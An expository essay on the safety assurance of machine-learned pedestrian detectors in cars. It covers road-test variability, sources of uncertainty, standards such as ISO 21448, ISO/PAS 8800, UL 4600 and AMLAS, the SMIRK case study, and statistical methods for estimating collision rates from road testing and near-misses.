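A road test cannot be repeated exactly, as a test on stored images can, because no two images on the road are quite the same. *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025), by the motoring organisation AAA, reports five runs of the same night-time test on one 2024 Honda Accord, on a closed course with low-beam headlights and no street lighting. In each run, the car approached at 40 km/h (±1.6 km/h) while a dummy crossed in front of it at walking pace. The car avoided the dummy twice, hit it once after slowing to 17.5 km/h, and hit it twice at full speed without any warning or braking. In daytime, the same car avoided the dummy in all five runs.

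These results show that a single pass means little for such a system, because an engineer who ran the test once could have accurately recorded either a success or a complete failure. We can't tell from them whether the variation came from a learned network, the radar or the logic that triggers the brakes.

Success under one condition also may not carry over to a similar one. When the dummy wore white, the CR-V in the IIHS tests cut its speed by 95% with the crossing lit to 10 lux but by only 62% at 20 lux, although one would expect more light to help. High-visibility clothing also affected different cars in opposite ways at night. In AAA's tests, the Accord went from two successes in five runs to none, while a Chevrolet Malibu went from one to three. With so few runs, chance could account for the Malibu's improvement, but a team still could not assume that a rival's list of triggering conditions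 fits its own car.

Conventional software is not always repeatable either. Rueß and Burton cite a NASA study of software that controlled a vehicle's acceleration. The study found that parts of the program could read the sensors in an unpredictable order, and it called the software "untestable". But in that case engineers could identify the defect and knew in principle how to remove it.

### Three sources of uncertainty, and doubt about the argument

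Burton and Herd identify three sources of uncertainty. Environmental uncertainty is not knowing which conditions the system will meet or how often. The detector's team doesn't know how many people will cross the road at dusk in dark coats, or which conditions it has failed to consider. Observation uncertainty comes from the sensors and the data. Lens flare can distort a camera image, a manhole cover can produce a false radar reflection, and a person labelling training images can mark a pedestrian as a post. System uncertainty comes from the network itself, which may respond differently to two images that look alike to a person.

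All three add to assurance uncertainty, the lack of knowledge about whether the safety argument itself is complete and valid. Suppose the network misses 5% of pedestrians in the team's test images. Its miss rate on real roads might be 4% or 15%, depending on how often each kind of scene occurs there, which the team doesn't know. Burton and Herd describe assurance uncertainty as ignorance of the difference between the estimated and the actual failure rate. A perfect record of the work done doesn't reduce that ignorance unless the work included finding out what the roads are like.

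### People and other machines respond to the car

Burton and Herd count other people as part of the environment. But unlike rain or darkness, people respond to the car. Interaction uncertainty is a lack of knowledge about how people and other systems will behave towards the system and respond to it. A pedestrian who has learned that cars stop automatically may step out sooner. A driver behind a car that sometimes brakes hard for a traffic cone may leave more room or overtake.

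Nobody yet knows how strong such responses would be, but their possibility limits what a team can learn from recordings. Recordings made before the detector goes into service show how people behave around cars without it. The team can replay them to find out whether the network would have recognised each pedestrian, but the pedestrian in a replay walks the same path whatever the car does. If the detector misses one in 1,000 of the people who step into danger, and people begin to step into danger three times as often, collisions triple even though the network and its measured miss rate have not changed.

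In Shaw's example from semiconductor manufacturing, an engineer's component collected measurements meant only for its own use. Other teams came to depend on the data without his knowledge, and they complained when he changed it. If they had compensated for a bug, fixing it could make their results wrong again, even though a review of that component alone would have approved the fix.

The driver is also part of the interaction. In SMIRK's hazard analysis, the driver is the backup when the system misses a pedestrian. Rueß and Burton doubt that a driver can serve as the fallback for emergency braking, because the system has to react faster than a human can. AAA's daytime tests of a Tesla Model 3 show how much the outcome can depend on the driver. With the dummy in ordinary clothes, the car gave a warning in all five runs but never braked automatically. The test driver lifted his foot from the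 accelerator within half a second of each warning, as the procedure required. The car then slowed slightly, which was enough to avoid the dummy by 14 to 22 centimetres in three runs. In the other two, it hit the dummy at about 26 km/h. If the driver had kept his foot down, the car would probably have hit the dummy in all five runs.

When several makers' automated vehicles meet in traffic, they form a system that nobody designed. Rueß and Burton warn that manufacturers have little or no control over such ad hoc systems, and that the individual vehicle may be the wrong thing to analyse. For example, one maker's car might brake at full power for an obstacle that isn't there, while another maker's car follows at a distance suited to following human drivers, who rarely brake this way. The cars could collide even if both meet their specifications. Burton and McDermid (2023), in *Closing the gaps*,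 call this a systemic failure, one that arises from interactions among a system's components or with its environment. They think that the usual methods of analysis, which examine how each part might fail and what would follow, are no longer sufficient to predict such failures. Process arguments are also limited here, because each maker can show how it developed its own car, but the traffic as a whole has no development process to cite.

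### Where numbers give way to judgement

A probability is only meaningful if somebody knows the possible outcomes and something about what produces them. The economist Sheila Dow arranged uncertainty in levels by how much of this knowledge is missing, and Burton and Herd apply the first four levels to safety arguments. The table adds an example for the detector at each level.

| Level | What is uncertain | For the detector |
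|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chance in the world itself, measured by its variance | Will it miss the next pedestrian, if its true miss rate is 5%? |
| 2 | How strongly the evidence supports a claim, measured for instance by a confidence interval | What is the true miss rate, after 50 misses in 1,000 test images? |
| 3 | Whether the evidence is complete and relevant | Do those 1,000 images represent the roads? |
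| 4 | Whether anybody knows how the problem is structured | Does the team know which kinds of pedestrian and condition matter? |

Burton and Herd combine the levels with a severity scale from the philosophers Bradley and Drechsler. Under certainty, we know everything relevant. Mild uncertainty leaves enough information for a precise judgement, such as a probability. Severe uncertainty allows only a partial or imprecise judgement, and ignorance allows none. The scale applies within each level, and growing severity at one level is a sign that the difficulty belongs to the next. A safety argument deserves high confidence if its uncertainty is at most mild at all four levels.

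The detector does well at level 2. Fifty misses in 1,000 images give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3.7% to 6.5% for the miss rate, which is below SMIRK's limit of 7%. But the calculation treats the images as independent random samples from the roads, and doubt about that assumption belongs to level 3. If the images show only 20 different people, the interval is much too narrow, and the calculation doesn't reveal this.

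Burton and Herd examine several claims about a pedestrian-recognition network, and three of them show the numbers giving out by stages:

- **"The requirements on the network are complete."** The team can measure the miss rate and the false-alarm rate precisely without knowing whether meeting both limits keeps people safe. If 1% of the pedestrians in the test images use wheelchairs, a network could miss every one of them and add only one percentage point to its overall miss rate. The doubt is at level 3, and Burton and Herd propose to reduce it by analysing the network's measured errors for their causes.
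- **"The check for unfamiliar images works."** SMIRK has such a check. The team can collect or generate strange images and count how many the check rejects, but that figure describes only the strange images it thought of. Really unfamiliar scenes are rare, and nobody can define them exactly without first defining the familiar ones. Burton and Herd place the doubt at levels 3 and 4.
- **"The team has defined the possible inputs well enough."** This takes an understanding of what counts as a pedestrian and of everything that can affect a pedestrian's appearance. Burton and Herd consider that only a qualitative definition is possible, so the uncertainty is at level 4 and may be severe or amount to ignorance.

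The claims also depend on one another. Nobody can judge whether the requirements are complete, or decide what the check should reject, without knowing what inputs to expect. The precise figures at level 2 therefore depend on an unquantified judgement at level 4.

### A gap at each principle

The "4+1" principles help to find where these doubts arise in a safety case. The table applies the principles to the detector, using the difficulties identified by Burton and Herd and at the Dagstuhl seminar.

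| Principle | Gap for the learned detector |
|---|---|
| 1. Safety requirements address the software's contribution to system hazards | The list of hazardous situations has no natural end, and there is no agreed way to get from "a safe car" to a miss rate for the network |
| 2. Detailed requirements keep the intent of the original ones | Training images replace many of the detailed requirements, and nobody can trace the word "pedestrian" to pixels |
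| 3. The software satisfies its safety requirements | A pass applies to the scenes in the test, and a similar scene may turn out differently |
| 4. Developers find and mitigate hazardous behaviour of the software | Engineers have no tested theory of how networks go wrong to direct their search |
| 4+1. Confidence matches the software's contribution to risk | Nobody has established which additional methods justify additional confidence |

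The last row weakens a process argument the most. Even for ordinary code, there is little evidence that stricter methods lower failure rates. In 2023, Burton and Herd found no consensus in industry on which methods are sufficient for evaluating a learned function whose failure could hurt someone. A year later, participants at Dagstuhl reported that engineers relied on test results alone to argue for the safety of learned components, and that there was no established framework for arguing from process. Some of them expected experiments, rather than a rigorous training process, to remain the basis for trusting such systems for the foreseeable future. Burton and colleagues propose extensions to conventional methods, but claim only that in combination these may partly reduce the gaps.

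### How much ignorance can a careful search remove?

A defender of process can reply that these are reasons for a better process. A team can search for triggering conditions, fix the ones it finds, and keep the system away from situations it doesn't understand. There is good evidence that this helps. In 2019, AAA tested four car models at night, and they failed to avoid a pedestrian dummy in all 16 runs. Darkness became a known triggering condition, test organisations began to give it more weight, and manufacturers improved their sensors and software. In 2025, newer versions of the same models avoided the dummy in 12 of 20 runs.

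Narrowing the task can remove even more ignorance. Burton and McDermid note that recognising traffic signs to warn a driver about the speed limit involves less uncertainty than recognising pedestrians in a city. Authorities publish the list of signs, and signs vary less in appearance than pedestrians do. Burton and Herd consider a 2021 safety argument for a learned function in a car's chassis control convincing. Its developers had a simple task and a simple kind of model, and could establish the relevant facts about both with high certainty.

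Engineers can also reduce the network's role. Rueß and Burton describe designs in which conventional software monitors the learned part and switches to a safer action when necessary. SMIRK does this to a limited extent, since the network's output has no effect until the radar reports an object on a collision course. But no simple rule can then distinguish a pedestrian from a traffic cone, which is why the team trained a network. Burton and Herd suggest avoiding the problem by requiring the system to detect every obstacle, human or not. For SMIRK, that would mean fewer missed pedestrians but more ghost braking.

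Limits on the operating domain have a similar weakness. A manufacturer can restrict a system to dry roads in daylight, and the car can check the time and whether the wipers are on. But the car can't prevent a road worker in reflective strips from walking into the area where the system is allowed to operate, and it may not detect that this has happened.

How much this matters depends on where the uncertainty lies. Burton and Herd think a convincing argument may be possible if the environment and task are uncertain but engineers understand the system well, or if the system is opaque but its task is simple and well defined. If the environment, task and system are all highly uncertain, they consider a convincing argument inconceivable with the methods of 2023. A deep network that detects pedestrians in city traffic seems to belong in that last group. SMIRK is deliberately restricted to a few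 rural scenes in an attempt to stay out of it. The classification is a reasoned judgement, not an experimental result. Burton also co-wrote *Safe AI* and *Closing the gaps* and contributed to the Dagstuhl seminar, so the agreement among these works is not independent confirmation.

Even when a search succeeds, the team has trouble showing that it was complete. Rueß and Burton cite a fatal crash that they attribute to a rare combination of four factors: a white truck, a bright sky behind it, and the truck's height and angle. If a team describes each scene by 30 yes-or-no features, there are 2³⁰ possible scenes, more than a billion. A systematic process can choose a much smaller set that still covers every combination of four features, because each scene contains 27,405 of them. But the process can only cover features on the list, so a team that hadn't thought of reflective strips would never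 test them.

Searching on the road can reveal conditions that nobody listed, but how much it reduces the risk depends on how many triggering conditions there are and how often each occurs, which the team doesn't know. Compare two detectors, each of which behaves dangerously once in 1,000 hours on average. The first has ten triggering conditions, each occurring about once in 10,000 hours. The second has 1,000, each occurring about once in a million hours. Suppose both teams search for 100,000 hours and fix whatever they find, and every fix works without making anything else worse. The first team will almost certainly find all ten conditions. The second will find about 95 of its 1,000, and its detector will still behave dangerously about once in 1,100 hours.

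The two teams followed the same process equally well, but the team that found more problems has the more dangerous detector. Bishop's bound on the failure rate has the same difficulty, because engineers can estimate the number of faults in conventional code from its length but have no comparable way to count the triggering conditions on a public road. Burton and McDermid accept that some unknown triggering conditions will inevitably remain for complex systems.

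The search log can help distinguish the two detectors. If nearly every condition in it appeared only once, many more probably remain unfound, whereas ten conditions that each appeared about ten times suggest that few remain. This inference holds only if the search drives resembled ordinary service and the roads and the people on them stay much the same. It also requires counts of what happened on the road, and records of the team's diligence can't substitute for them.

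## What do the newer standards for machine learning require, and what does compliance show?

Standards bodies have responded to these difficulties with documents that address machine learning or the harm it can cause without a malfunction. A certificate of compliance with one of them could support any of three claims. The weakest is that the team carried out the required activities, such as testing the detector on images of children. A stronger claim is that the results are trustworthy, because the labels were correct and the testers were independent. The strongest is that the detector misses so few people that the car is safe enough to sell. The documents support the first claim well and the second to some extent, but they mostly leave the developer to decide what is safe enough.

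### Road vehicles

ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers harm from functional insufficiencies. For each hazard, the team looks for triggering conditions and changes the design if the risk is too high. It then verifies the system in known hazardous scenarios, such as a pedestrian in dark clothes at dusk. The team must also search for unknown hazardous scenarios and add any it finds to the known ones. It can stop when it estimates that the remaining risk from known and unknown scenarios is acceptable.

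The developer chooses the criterion for "acceptable". *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) lists principles to choose from: the new system must be at least as safe overall as the one it replaces, its benefits must outweigh any risks it introduces, or risk must be as low as reasonably practicable. The last of these doesn't set a numerical limit. The developer then breaks the criterion down into targets for each class of scenario. The paper's example of a target is one undesired event per million kilometres. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about three million kilometres without an event, by the zero-failure formula.

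Abbaspour and colleagues at the chipmaker Qualcomm also show why compliance with the older ISO 26262 can't replace this work. They analysed a car that lets the driver take both hands off the wheel on motorways. On a similar road beside a motorway, the car might misjudge its position and offer hands-off driving where the feature doesn't work. ISO 26262 grades a hazard by its severity, how often the situation arises and how easily the driver can control it. This hazard fell below the lowest safety grade, so a team could comply without taking special measures against it. ISO 21448 still requires an assessment, because the mistake could injure someone and the driver might not be able to prevent the injury.

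ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adds requirements specific to AI. It is a "publicly available specification", which is quicker to produce and more provisional than a full standard. All three documents would apply to the pedestrian detector. Only ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800 apply to a battery-charge estimator described in *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025), because it has no complex sensors.

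Under ISO/PAS 8800, the team starts with a safety argument and a set of safety requirements for the AI system. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) notes that the team maintains the argument throughout the system's life. Each safety requirement must be linked to data requirements, and each of those data requirements back to the safety requirement, so that an assessor can find out, for example, which images support a claim about children. The team must also analyse the data set for gaps that could cause harm.

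This safety analysis is iterative. If tests show that the detector often misses people half hidden by parked cars, the team looks for the cause and may find that the training data contains too few such images. It then adds a data requirement, collects more images, retrains the network and tests it again. After release, the team monitors the system and must approve any modified version before using it.

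ISO/PAS 8800 doesn't specify how rarely the network may fail. According to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), the standard assumes that somebody has already turned the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates for the AI component. That assumption doesn't hold for cars that drive themselves until they ask the driver to take over.

A worked example by Abbaspour and colleagues, offered only as a proof of concept, shows how difficult this step is. They require the module that recognises motorways to be right at least 99% of the time and to make no more than one error in ten hours. The module gives at least five answers a second, or 180,000 in ten hours, so the 99% limit alone would allow 1,800 errors. Even one error in ten hours is about one per 1,000 kilometres at motorway speed. The target is one undesired event per million kilometres, so at most one error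 in 1,000 can lead to such an event, and the engineers would have to establish that ratio by testing.

UL 4600, an American standard whose third edition appeared in 2023, is built around the safety case. The developer of a self-driving vehicle must write one that addresses long lists of hazards and common mistakes, and an independent assessor examines the argument and its evidence. The developer can choose the methods but must define metrics that would reveal, once the vehicle is on the road, that the argument no longer holds. This largely answers Rushby's complaint that standards specify evidence and leave out the argument. However, UL 4600 sets no limit on the vehicle's risk. It covers only vehicles that drive without human supervision, so an emergency-braking assistant falls outside its scope.

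### Aviation, industry and machinery

In March 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published the second issue of its guidance on machine learning, covering systems that assist a person or work in a team with one. It turns the V-model into a W by adding steps for preparing the data, training the model and verifying it. Engineers must then check that the model still behaves correctly after they convert it to run on the aircraft's computer. In November 2025, EASA proposed formal specifications based on this work. The standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE formed a joint group to write a process standard, ARP6983/ED-324. Like DO-178, both efforts call for more work where a failure would be worse.

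ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in January 2024, covers AI in functional safety generally. It sorts AI technology into three classes. Existing safety standards are sufficient for the first class, additional methods could make them sufficient for the second, and no known methods could do so for the third. As a technical report, it contains no requirements to comply with. ISO and IEC planned a successor with requirements, ISO/IEC TS 22440. A third edition of IEC 61508 was also in preparation when the report came out. The 2010 edition mentions AI only as a technique for correcting faults, and advises against it at SIL 2 and above.

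From 20 January 2027, the EU Machinery Regulation requires an outside body to assess safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning. These could include a camera system that stops a robot when somebody comes near. The AI Act of 2024 adds duties for high-risk systems, including risk management, suitable data, record-keeping and human oversight. It also requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy without giving a figure. These duties were due to apply to AI in regulated products from August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them by up to a year. Cars come under separate approval rules, so the Act's high-risk duties don't apply directly to the pedestrian detector.

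### The six stages of AMLAS

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is a free method from the University of York for building a safety case for a learned component. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out the original version, and *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) revises it. At the end of each stage, the team fills in an argument template in Goal Structuring Notation. The table follows the pedestrian detector through the stages, using details from SMIRK.

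| Stage | What it produces for the detector | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | A description of the car and its roads, and the requirement to identify pedestrians less than four seconds from a collision | The component meets the safety requirements assigned to it on the stated roads |
| 2. Requirements | Limits on misses and false alarms, and a requirement to recognise people whatever their size, pose or appearance | These measurable requirements preserve the intent of the original one |
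| 3. Data | Requirements on the images, and separate sets for training, internal tests and final verification | The data is relevant, complete, accurate and balanced enough |
| 4. Learning | The trained network, a log of design decisions and internal test results | The team developed the network in a suitable way, and it passes internal tests |
| 5. Verification | Results from independent testers on images that the developers never used | The network meets its requirements on new data |
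| 6. Deployment | Tests of the whole system, and a record of known errors | The requirements still hold once the network is in the car |

Together, the stages form an argument that the network meets its requirements, but not that those requirements make the car safe. The argument includes an explicit assumption that the system's safety engineers gave the component the right requirements, and Hawkins and colleagues treat targets for acceptable risk as an input to the method.

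An example by Paterson and colleagues shows how much depends on this input. To set requirements for a stop-sign detector, they begin with how many signs a careful human driver might miss in 1,000 miles, then consider how many images the camera takes of each sign and how far away the car must start braking. From these they arrive at a requirement to detect the sign correctly in 95% of images within 80 metres, but they don't show the calculation. They acknowledge that it is still an open question how to define precise metrics for safety requirements and how to justify the desired data properties on safety grounds.

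*A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) also criticizes AMLAS for concentrating on development and for requiring teams to fill in its arguments by hand, which may be impractical for large systems. Paterson and colleagues do call for monitoring after release, but they list how to do it as another open question.

### What happened when a team applied all of it

Borg and colleagues believe that SMIRK was the first complete application of AMLAS by people other than its authors. In SMIRK's few rural scenes, the car drives at up to 70 km/h in clear daylight on a single-lane road. There is no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who moves in a straight line at a constant speed. Even so, AMLAS required 34 documents, data sets and other items, and the team found the resulting safety case large.

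The simulator supplied eight human figures to represent pedestrians and five plain shapes, such as cones and cubes, to represent other objects. Each figure went through 616 scenarios with different speeds, angles and distances. The team trained the network on three figures, used two others for internal tests and kept three for final verification: a woman in business clothes, a child and a male construction worker. Engineers from a different company ran the final verification. The table gives their results for the network alone and with the check that rejects unfamiliar images.

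| Requirement | Limit | Network alone | With the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False alarms per image within 80 m | 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-image sequences with more than one miss, within 80 m | 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The network met the limit on false alarms only with the check, but the check made the system miss almost 18 times as many close pedestrians and exceed the limit in the last row. Borg and colleagues still recorded a pass because their test report compares the result with a limit of 3%, while the written requirement allows only 1%. The mismatch remained after a formal inspection of the requirements and independent testing.

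In the published data, the check raised misses of the construction worker from 54 to 2,600, but misses of the woman only from 74 to 87. All the extra misses were within 50 metres. The three figures went through the same scenarios, so about a third of the close images should show the worker. On that estimate, his miss rate is between 8 and 9%, above the 7% limit, although the average for all three figures is only 3.2%. Borg and colleagues analysed children separately as the most difficult group, but most of the missed images of the child were beyond 80 metres, outside the range of the requirements. The check worked as designed. It rejected images that didn't resemble the training data, and many images of the construction worker apparently fell into that group.

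The system tests went better. The team reduced 2,754 possible combinations of conditions to 38 scenarios that covered every pair of conditions. SMIRK started braking at the first opportunity in all 25 scenarios with a pedestrian, including four with the construction worker, and never braked for a plain shape. It avoided a collision in 23 of the 25. In one of the other two, a pedestrian ran towards the car from 20 metres away, and the car hit them at almost its full speed of 58 km/h. That scenario still met the requirement that SMIRK start braking.

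Borg and colleagues acknowledge many of the limits. The simulated scenes hardly vary except for moving clouds, and all pedestrians look identical to the radar. The check was so unreliable at short range that the team switched it off within 10 metres. A rejected object stays rejected, so one early mistake about a real person could prevent braking for the rest of the encounter. The team did not systematically analyse how the safety case would carry over to a real car. The companies involved were also reluctant to appear liable, so the project removed most of the record of each partner's contributions, making this part of the process evidence harder to verify.

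### What a certificate would be worth

SMIRK's team carried out the activities that AMLAS requires and documented them unusually well. The results are fairly trustworthy, because the testers were independent and the team published enough detail for outsiders to find the mistakes. But the safety case doesn't show that a 7% miss rate is safe enough. The requirement to recognise 93% of pedestrians within 80 metres came from an example in the AMLAS guidance, which states that its examples are only for clarification. Borg and colleagues' tests confirmed only that SMIRK could meet this requirement.

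Compliance with any of the documents that contain requirements supports the claim that a team did certain activities. The table shows what else compliance supports and what each document leaves to the developer.

| Document | Support for trusting the results | What the developer must still settle |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | Tests in known hazardous scenarios and a search for unknown ones | The criterion for acceptable risk and the targets derived from it |
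| ISO/PAS 8800 | Links between safety requirements and data, and analysis of both the data and the model | Error rates for the AI component |
| UL 4600 | Independent assessment of the whole argument | The level of risk that the argument must justify |
| EASA guidance | Verification of the data, the model and its converted version | Performance limits for the model |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Suggested properties and methods, but no requirements | Which methods are enough for the technology used |
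| EU Machinery Regulation and AI Act | Assessment by an outside body in some cases | What counts as "appropriate" accuracy |
| AMLAS | Separate data sets, independent verification and an explicit argument | Acceptable risk and the requirements derived from it |

It makes sense to leave these thresholds to the developer, because a miss rate that is harmless in a car with a second, independent sensor could be deadly in a car without one, and a committee can't know which car it is regulating. But a developer might choose a limit that its network already meets. An independent assessor helps only by asking how the developer chose the limit as well as whether the network met it. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) warns that misused compliance terms can create a false sense of safety. "Compliant with ISO/PAS 8800" could easily have this effect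 if buyers took it to mean that somebody had approved the miss rate.

None of these documents yet has a service record comparable to DO-178's three decades in aviation. For now, the argument for them is that they direct a team's attention to the right problems. That argument is reasonable, because a team that had to link the appearance requirement to results for each figure would have had a good chance of noticing the construction worker.

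### Cars that follow instructions

In some newer driving systems, a single model takes camera images and instructions in ordinary language, and produces both driving actions and an explanation of them. Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems*, find that existing methods, including AMLAS, have no argument patterns for the hazards these instructions create. For example, a passenger might tell the car to reverse while somebody is standing behind it. A list of forbidden commands wouldn't solve the problem, because the same instruction would be harmless in an empty car park.

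The paper proposes one pattern for arguing that the car rejects dangerous instructions and another for arguing that it accepts safe ones. The second is necessary because a car that refused every instruction would satisfy the first. Ordinary hazard analysis considers only what could go wrong, so the paper extends it to include the expected results of safe instructions. The paper applies the patterns to SimLingo, a system that runs in a simulator, for nine driving situations such as overtaking and reversing. It leaves ambiguous and deliberately malicious instructions for later work.

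Paterson and colleagues say that AMLAS is mainly for conventional learned components, not for large language models. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) note that when a system is built on a large language model, an outside supplier may change the model without notice. A carmaker that relied on one could follow every stage correctly and still have a safety case that described a model its cars no longer used.

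## How much can testing and operating data show by themselves?

A developer who must choose the acceptable miss rate anyway could ignore process, measure the network's miss rate and compare it with the limit. There are good reasons to do this with a learned system. Engineers can remove the bugs they find in ordinary code, so a standard can reasonably require them to fix every one. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving*, which describes the safety work behind a BMW that drives itself in motorway traffic jams, points out that this rule doesn't suit perception. A pedestrian detector will still fail in some cases, however intensively a team tests it. The safety of people crossing the road depends on how often it fails, and the direct way to find out is to count the failures. Zhao, Salako and colleagues add that machine learning rules out most established ways of gaining confidence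 in a system, which makes evidence from operation even more important.

A network that always gives the same answer for the same image can still have a failure probability, because the images it receives vary by chance. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, defines that probability as how often the network receives images that cause it to fail. Aviation sets no numerical failure probability for conventional software, but Pai expects that learned components in aircraft will have to meet numerical targets.

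### The rate on the road and the rate in the test

In *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, Burton and Herd define acceptable safety as a condition on everything the system will meet in service. Let P(i) be the probability that the next input is i. Let A stand for the assumptions about the input, for example that the car is on one of the stated roads and the lens is clean. Let G stand for the guarantee, for example that the network detects any pedestrian within 50 metres. The system is acceptably safe if:

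(sum of P(i) over inputs that satisfy both A and G) / (sum of P(i) over inputs that satisfy A) ≥ AC

The left side is the probability that the network meets its guarantee when the assumptions hold. The acceptance criterion, AC, is the lowest tolerable value of that probability. If the network may miss at most 7% of pedestrians, AC is 0.93.

Nobody can calculate the left side for a public road, because nobody knows P(i). The team has a set of test inputs instead, and from those that satisfy A it calculates:

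λ = (test inputs on which the network breaks its guarantee) / (all test inputs)

It accepts the network if 1 − λ ≥ AC. This estimate gives every test image the same weight, but the condition weights each input by how often it occurs. The difference would not matter if the network were equally likely to fail on every input. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* rejects that assumption because of what engineers know about how these networks fail.

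Suppose the detector misses 1% of pedestrians by day and 20% at dusk, and one encounter in ten happens at dusk. Its miss rate on the road is then 2.9%. A test set with equal numbers of day and dusk images gives 10.5%, and one recorded entirely in daylight gives 1%. The first test would reject the network under a 7% limit that it meets on the road, and the second would accept it under a 2% limit that it exceeds.

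The estimate is therefore only as good as the assumptions that connect it to the road:

- The test inputs represent the inputs that the car will meet, in the right proportions.
- They are independent of one another, unlike many images of the same few people.
- The labels are correct. Suppose that a test set shows 10,000 pedestrians and the network misses 20 of them. If the people who labelled the images overlooked 15 of the same 20, the test reports five misses and a rate four times too low.
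- The system in the test is the one that customers will drive, with the same network, camera and software.
- The environment stays as it was. New fashions in clothing or a rise in the number of electric scooters can change the miss rate although nobody has touched the car.

### How far a fleet must drive

Driving on public roads avoids some of these difficulties, since the system meets inputs in the mixture that occurs there and collisions need no labelling. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) describes how an annex to ISO 21448 derives a test distance for automatic emergency braking. The annex deals with ghost braking, in which the system brakes without cause and the car behind can run into it. The system may do this no more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions. The limit is therefore the average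 distance between such collisions, calculated by dividing the distance that all vehicles travel in a year by the number of rear-end collisions in that year.

This benchmark involves choices that statistics cannot settle. Treating every ghost braking as a collision is cautious, because many would harm nobody, but comparing the system with all rear-end collisions is generous, because emergency braking cannot prevent all of them. The annex also allows a safety factor, and a factor of two would double the distance.

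If the limit is one collision per 3.85 million km, the zero-failure formula requires about 11.5 million km without a collision to show with 95% confidence that the system meets it. A hundred test cars, each covering 400 km a day, would need nine and a half months to drive that far.

If one collision happens during the test, the team needs about 18.3 million km in total, far enough that a car at the limit would have had more than one collision with 95% probability. To find this distance, the team solves e^(−m)(1 + m) = 0.05, where m is the expected number of collisions at the limit, and multiplies the result, m = 4.74, by 3.85 million km. This calculation is valid only if the team planned the longer test from the start. If it sets out to drive 11.5 million km and extends the test only after a collision, a car exactly at the limit gets two chances to pass and will pass about 7.6% of the time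 instead of 5%.

Safe cars often fail such a test too. A car twice as safe as the limit requires still has a 78% chance of at least one collision in 11.5 million km.

A software change late enough in testing adds more to the required distance than a collision does. If the team updates the network after 5.8 million km, the count normally restarts, and the total rises to 17.3 million km. If the team finishes the original schedule instead, the distance driven after the update supports only a claim of at most about one collision per 1.9 million km at 95% confidence. A collision is also likely to lead to a software change, because engineers who learn why a car crashed will want to correct the cause.

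These figures assume that collisions follow a Poisson distribution, so they also assume a constant average rate, as the zero-failure formula does. That assumption will not hold if the fleet drives mostly in summer, or mostly on motorways, and people will drive the car all year in towns.

Measurement alone can work when the target is modest. In the BMW framework's example, a lane-keeping assistant is allowed to drift out of its lane once in 1,000 hours because the driver can easily correct it. Three thousand hours without such a failure would be enough. Without a driver to step in, the targets are much stricter. *On Statistical Methods for Safety Validation of Automated Vehicles* (Åsljung, 2022) notes that fatal accidents may occur less than once in 100 million km. To match that rate with 95% confidence, a hundred cars would have to drive for about 20 years without a death. Åsljung objects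 that a developer cannot repeat such a test before every release. A draft of the technical specification ISO/TS 5083 suggests that cars which drive themselves until they ask the driver to take over need about as much road testing as current driver assistance. Betschinske and colleagues point out that the usual derivation would give an unachievable distance for such cars. The draft's amount is therefore a judgement about what seems appropriate, unsupported by that calculation.

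### Learning from near-misses

Near-misses are much more common than collisions, and extreme value theory offers a way to estimate the collision rate from them. Civil engineers use it, for example, to decide how high to build a sea wall that must last 100 years when they have only ten years of sea-level records. They fit a curve to the highest levels on record and extend it to levels that nobody has seen.

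For a car, the team needs a measure of how close each situation came to a collision. One is the brake threat number, which is the deceleration needed to avoid a collision divided by the deceleration that the car can achieve. Above 1, braking alone can no longer prevent the collision. The team keeps only the peaks above some threshold u and fits a generalised Pareto distribution to them. The chance that such a peak also exceeds a higher value x is then:

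(1 + ξ(x − u)/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here σ is the scale, and ξ is the shape, which controls how quickly extreme values become rare. When ξ is zero, the expression becomes e^(−(x − u)/σ). Setting x to 1 and multiplying by the rate at which peaks pass the threshold gives an estimated collision rate, even if the car has never had a collision.

The estimate can depend heavily on the shape. Suppose a car records 100 peaks above 0.5 in 10,000 km and σ is 0.05. The table compares three possible shapes.

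| Shape ξ | Peaks above 0.7 to expect among the 100 | Estimated distance between collisions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.5 | 102,000 km |
| 0 | 1.8 | 2.2 million km |
| −0.05 | 1.2 | 105 million km |

A record with two peaks above 0.7 would fit any of the three, yet the estimates differ by a factor of about 1,000. More driving narrows the range, and the method's confidence intervals account for this uncertainty, but they assume that one curve describes both near-misses and collisions.

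There is some evidence that extreme value theory can estimate how often collisions happen. In *Validation of Collision Frequency Estimation Using Extreme Value Theory*, Åsljung, Nilsson and Fredriksson applied it to 250,000 km of human driving and got an estimate that was reasonable compared with the statistics for rear-end collisions. The result depends heavily on the measure used. The brake threat number gave credible results, but a measure based on the time left before a collision did less well. The choice of threshold also matters. Åsljung (2017), in *On Safety Validation of Automated Driving Systems using Extreme Value Theory*, reports that fitting the curve to only the few most extreme events made the drivers look much safer than average. He attributes this to their being trained test drivers, which is plausible, but a fit that was too optimistic would give the same result.

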